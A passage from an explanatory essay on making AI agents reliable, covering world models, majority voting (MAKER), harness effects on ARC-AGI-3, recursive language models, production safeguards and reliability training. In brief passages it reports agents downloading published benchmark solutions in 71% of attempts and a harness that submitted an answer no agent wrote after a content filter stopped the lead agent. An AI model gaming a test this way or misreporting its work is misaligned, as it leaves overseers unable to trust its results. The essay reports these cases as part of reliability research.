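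The checker also wasn't essential for capability. A year after AlphaProof's result, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. But without Lean, human experts had to read the proofs to check them.

In messy work, errors often come from the part that nobody can state formally. A checker that has the shop's old policy will approve a late refund every time. Someone could write a rule for deciding which order a customer means, such as choosing the latest one, but the rule would sometimes be wrong and the checker could not detect the error.

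One response is to let the system refuse to act. *GURU* (2026) proposes a design for spacecraft and nuclear reactors in which a JEPA world model is one tightly limited component. Symbolic checks examine its plans, and a separate gate blocks action when the situation looks too unfamiliar. A shop's agent built this way would pass unusual refunds to a person. That should limit the damage from mistakes, but people will have to handle more cases as the work gets messier.

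### The candidates compared

The table summarises the four proposals. The entries for the causes each proposal targets are rough judgements, and the last column covers only the work described above.

| Candidate | What it changes | Cause of failure it targets | Largest test so far | Evidence from repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World models (JEPA) | What the network predicts and how the system chooses actions | Acting without predicting the result, especially when errors can't be undone | A predictor with 8 billion weights, on simple tasks with a robot arm | 15 of 27 robot tasks succeeded five times out of five, in a study with a smaller model; none on office work |
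| Recurrent reasoning | How many times the network revises its answer | Too little computation before an answer | 27 million weights, on ARC-AGI puzzles | None |
| State-space and hybrid models | How the network stores earlier text | The cost of long histories | Full-size language models, including Jamba and Qwen3-Next | None that isolates the effect of the network |
| Neurosymbolic systems | Adds explicit rules and checkers | Misapplied rules and unchecked steps | Olympiad problems translated into Lean | None on agents, though every proof that Lean accepts is valid |

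## Can agents be made reliable without a new architecture?

Engineers have long built reliable machines from parts that fail. Error-correcting codes, for example, routinely repair bits that flip in computer memory and on phone lines. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann described how to build a reliable machine from faulty components by running many copies of each and taking majority votes. The method depends on the copies failing independently. Some researchers now want to treat language models as cheap, faulty parts of a larger system.

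### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 discs takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that work through the whole puzzle alone usually succeed with up to five or six discs and almost always fail with more.

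The system, called MAKER, works in three steps.

1. *Split.* Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. *Vote.* The software sends the same prompt several times and accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other.
3. *Discard.* The software throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.

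Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. For every order of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly *k* more votes, so the mirror image is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times as likely. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

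and the chance of a perfect run is this number multiplied by itself once for each move. The table shows the results for a model that gets 99% of single moves right.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a vote picks the wrong move | Chance of a perfect run | Expected model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | Practically 0% | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically 0% | 2.1 million |
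| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

Requiring the winning move to lead by one more vote makes a wrong move about 99 times rarer but adds only about a million calls. Without voting, a model would have to make only one mistake in a million moves to match the 34%, so voting with *k* = 3 has the same effect as cutting the model's error rate by a factor of 10,000.

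In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and set *k* to 3. The model got about one move in 1,000 wrong. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

### What breaks the voting

Voting fails when the copies make the same mistake. Suppose the model is right only 40% of the time on a particular move. With *k* = 4, the right answer wins the vote 16% of the time, and with *k* = 10 less than 2%, so more voting makes the result worse. *LEAD* (2026) found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which some moves are much harder than others. On the hard moves, the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and a larger voting budget did not help.

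The Tower of Hanoi votes also showed signs of shared errors. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would explain. Discarding long or badly formatted answers prevented some of these cases. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes as another remedy. But if a customer has two recent orders and the model tends to pick the newer one, every copy will probably pick it however the prompt is worded.

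Letting the copies discuss the answer isn't guaranteed to fix the problem either. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of when checks between agents remove errors. The theory doesn't cover general debate between language models, because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

MAKER also depends on someone knowing how to split up the job. Meyerson and colleagues put the winning strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. A few lines of ordinary code could solve the puzzle with that strategy, but they chose the puzzle to test long execution. They had promising early results with agents that work out for themselves how to split up large multiplications. They see the central open question as whether there are important problems that nobody can split into small enough steps.

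Irreversible actions are also a difficulty, but a smaller one than they may seem, because several copies of the agent can propose a refund and the software can then send the winning proposal once. But voting adds no information, so if a payment times out, someone still has to check the payment log to see whether the money went through.

### How much the harness matters

A change to the harness can produce what looks like a leap. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the day the model came out in September 2026, it scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness that uses features designed by OpenAI.

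In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets long. Its best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run. With the second harness, the score also depended far less on how much the model reasoned. Across six levels of reasoning effort, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the second.

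ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The standard-harness score compares models through the same minimal interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action and later dropped its oldest moves too. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

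The harness made a huge difference, but it wasn't enough by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol got much the same help as GPT-6 Astra and still scored far lower, although on a different set of games. But other models can gain as much from a harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with one built by Nvidia.

#### When the harness hardly matters

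Among finished products, the choice of harness seems to matter much less. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add special tools, long instructions and automatic summaries.

On 45 hard software repairs, the average difference between any two harnesses was at most 1.5 percentage points. Switching harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. The choice of model mattered far more, with Claude Opus 5.5 solving 36 to 38 of the tasks, depending on the harness, and the weakest model solving 10 to 15.

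The 13% can also be converted to the Princeton score for outcome consistency. If a task has a chance *p* of success, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the score is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). Disagreement on 13% of tasks therefore means a score of about 0.74, so these harnesses, which people use every day, leave a good deal of variation between runs.

OpenCode was an exception with two models. It scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others with one model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit, but 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with another.

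Other studies find larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses, and scores varied more between harnesses than between models. In six of nine comparisons, switching the harness reversed which of two models scored higher. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found such reversals. But some of the reversals could be due to chance. The models in the first study were only 2.5 to 5 points apart, and Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same setup differed by up to 6 points.

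These results are consistent with each other if a harness matters most when it fails to provide something the model needs, such as a memory of the model's own plans. Once a harness provides the basics, refining it further seems to add little to the average success rate.

### Recursive language models

Long inputs are one case where a different harness can still help a lot. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps a long text out of the model's prompt and stores it as a variable in a programming environment. The model receives only the text's length and first few words. It then writes code to look at parts of the text, and the code can call the model again on each part. The results go into other variables, so the main model never has to read everything at once.

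For example, a shop might want to find every pair of customers who sent the same photo description of a damaged parcel. The model could write a loop that summarises each of 10,000 emails in a separate call, then compare the summaries.

The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5. The recursive version used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, for the calls on individual parts.

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With repeated summaries | OpenCode, text in a file | Recursive |
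|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a code collection | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Combine facts from 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Classify and count items in a list | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Compare nearly all pairs of items | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

On the first two tasks, an ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did slightly better, so most of the gain there came from moving the text out of the prompt. The recursive calls mattered more on the other two, where the answer depends on almost every item or pair of items. Removing those calls lowered the score from 56.0 to 36.0 on the counting task and from 58.0 to 43.9 on the pairs task.

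The method can also make a model worse at some tasks. On a test of long reasoning, it lowered GPT-5.2's mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%, even though it raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% and the chess score from 36.6% to 93.0%. With hints on how to split up the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0%. As with MAKER, the result depended on someone knowing a good way to divide the work.

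Letting the calls make their own calls is also risky. With one open model, Qwen3-Coder, a second level of recursion cut the score on the counting task from 48.0 to 26.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to coding mistakes that spread to the lower calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with other models and found that deeper recursion led to needless calls, broken formatting and long delays.

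### Catching errors in production

Companies also surround the model with ordinary software that catches particular kinds of failure. Pathak argues in *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models* that agents fail at work mainly because this software is missing. Each of his examples combines several cases, so they show how failures can happen but not how common they are.

The simplest method is a fixed workflow, in which code decides the order of the steps and calls the model only where something needs interpreting. In the refund case, the model would read the email, and code would count the days since delivery and compare the amounts. This prevents skipped steps and wrong sums. Salesforce's *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* describes an agent that, by the company's account, became much more reliable after engineers moved arithmetic and scheduling out of the model. But fixed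 workflows are less flexible. A customer who wants half her order refunded and the rest exchanged may not fit any branch.

Typed tool calls specify what each value must be, such as a positive number for an amount. The software rejects calls that don't fit, and it can check a tool's response the same way before passing it to the model. But a wrong value can have the right type. AAIF's *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production* gives the example of an agent that reads a mistyped support ticket and changes the address on account 132 instead of 123. The customer database accepts the change and reports success. Engineers also have to write these specifications and update them whenever a tool changes.

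Checkpoints save the agent's progress after each confirmed step, so a crash doesn't force it to start again. The software attaches a unique number, called an idempotency key, to each action that must happen only once, such as a payment. If a refund request times out, the agent can resend it with the same key, and the payment system will recognise the repeat. This solves the timeout problem without a better model, provided the payment system supports such keys. The harness should choose the key, because a model may word its second request differently, which would change any key computed from the wording.

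Rollback goes further and reverses completed steps. Engineers pair each step with an action that undoes it, and after a failure the software runs these actions in reverse order. Writing them takes a lot of work, and some steps, such as sending an email to a customer, cannot really be undone.

Restoring an earlier state also doesn't help if the agent's plan was wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. They judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

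Verifiers look more promising for such errors. In 72% of the failed runs, the agents had seen or written something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate model checking for contradictions could have noticed many of them. But Wang and colleagues didn't run such a verifier, and they used Claude to analyse the records. They also studied only failures, so their results don't show how often a verifier would object to work that was fine.

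False alarms could be a large part of a verifier's cost. Suppose the agent gets 1% of 10,000 monthly refunds wrong, and a verifier catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct refunds. The verifier would cut the errors from 100 to 10, but staff would have to review 495 correct refunds. If the verifier is the same model as the agent, it may also make the same mistakes.

Permission limits restrict what an agent can do even if everything else fails. AAIF recommends giving an agent single-use permission for one exact action, such as one change of address on account 123. A limit on total refunds per order would stop the agent from splitting a refund to get around its cap. Warnings are much weaker. In a test that AAIF cites, a warning not to trust stored text still left one kind of contamination at 33.3%, down from 88.8%. When Liu and Han first let agents use the web, agents using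 DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han blocked network access. But tight limits also stop some legitimate work, and someone has to set them for each type of job.

The last resort is to hand the case to a person. A person can catch errors that no program can define, such as choosing the wrong one of two orders, but this takes staff time and makes customers wait. It also works only if the system hands over the right cases. AAIF suggests handing over when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, but some of the most capable agents give confidence ratings that barely distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. A simple rule, such as handing over whenever the customer has more than one recent order, may work better.

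All this software can fail too. One of the systems that Wang and colleagues examined had 58 failed runs in the public collection. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. The published labels mostly attributed the failures to one of the other agents.

### Training the same network to be more reliable

Developers can also train for reliability without changing the network. One way is to put faults into the practice tasks, such as tools that time out, renamed database fields, outdated policies and customers who leave things out. A practice payment system that never fails gives an agent no incentive to check the log before paying again. OpenAI did something similar, with good results, when it trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks. This approach can only prepare a model for the kinds of fault developers think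 to include, and each one takes work to build.

Another way is to reward consistency. Ordinary training rewards each successful attempt regardless of the others. Developers could instead give a reward only when five attempts at a task all succeed. If the agent's success rate is *p*, the average reward would be *p*⁵, and a small rise in *p* would increase it by 5*p*⁴ times as much as in ordinary training. That is 0.3 times as much at a 50% success rate, but 3.3 times at 90% and 4.8 times at 99%. Training would then give most weight to tasks the agent can nearly always do and very little to the hardest ones, so the agent might become more consistent but less capable. The reward also has to depend on correct results, because an agent rewarded only for agreement could earn the reward by making the same mistake five times.

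Developers can also give credit for abstaining by penalising wrong actions more than requests for help, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. If abstaining earns too much credit, the agent will hand over cases it could have handled. OpenAI struggled with a similar balance in GPT-6.1 Astra.

Training can improve a model without changing its architecture. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively. Its scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%, and it made fewer mistakes and ran more than three times as fast. These scores are averages, so they don't show whether repeated attempts agree. Such training can also tie a model to one setup. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness lost as much as 29 points when run on another.

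### Whether narrow systems are enough

One objection is that these systems are reliable because they are narrow. The Tower of Hanoi has one kind of step, a known strategy and no missing information. A fixed workflow works because someone has already found the exceptions and removed the ambiguity. On this view, engineers have made the setting less messy instead of building an agent that can cope with mess, much as Waymo mapped a city before sending in its cars.

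But most useful work may be narrow enough for current agents to handle reliably. Companies already divide jobs among fallible people and use forms, spending limits and second signatures to catch their mistakes. Much of the refund job can be divided the same way. Suppose that in 9,000 of 10,000 monthly cases the customer has only one recent order, so code can pick it. If the agent picks the wrong order 2% of the time, giving it only the other 1,000 cases cuts its mistakes from 200 a month to 20, and it can avoid most of those by asking the customer. Companies that use agents today mostly limit them to short, supervised tasks, which suggests that narrow systems are already worth paying for.

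Whether the reply succeeds depends largely on how often a job repeats. If a refund workflow costs $50,000 to build and test, a shop with 10,000 refunds a month pays about 42 cents per refund in the first year. Nobody would spend that much on a single freelance project worth $200, the median price in the Remote Labor Index. Such work also tends to lack automatic checks, and nobody can write a workflow for a research question before knowing what the answer looks like. Engineering could therefore make agents dependable in repetitive office work long before it does in jobs that differ every time. A general agent would be most valuable in those varied jobs, where the case for a new idea is harder to dismiss.
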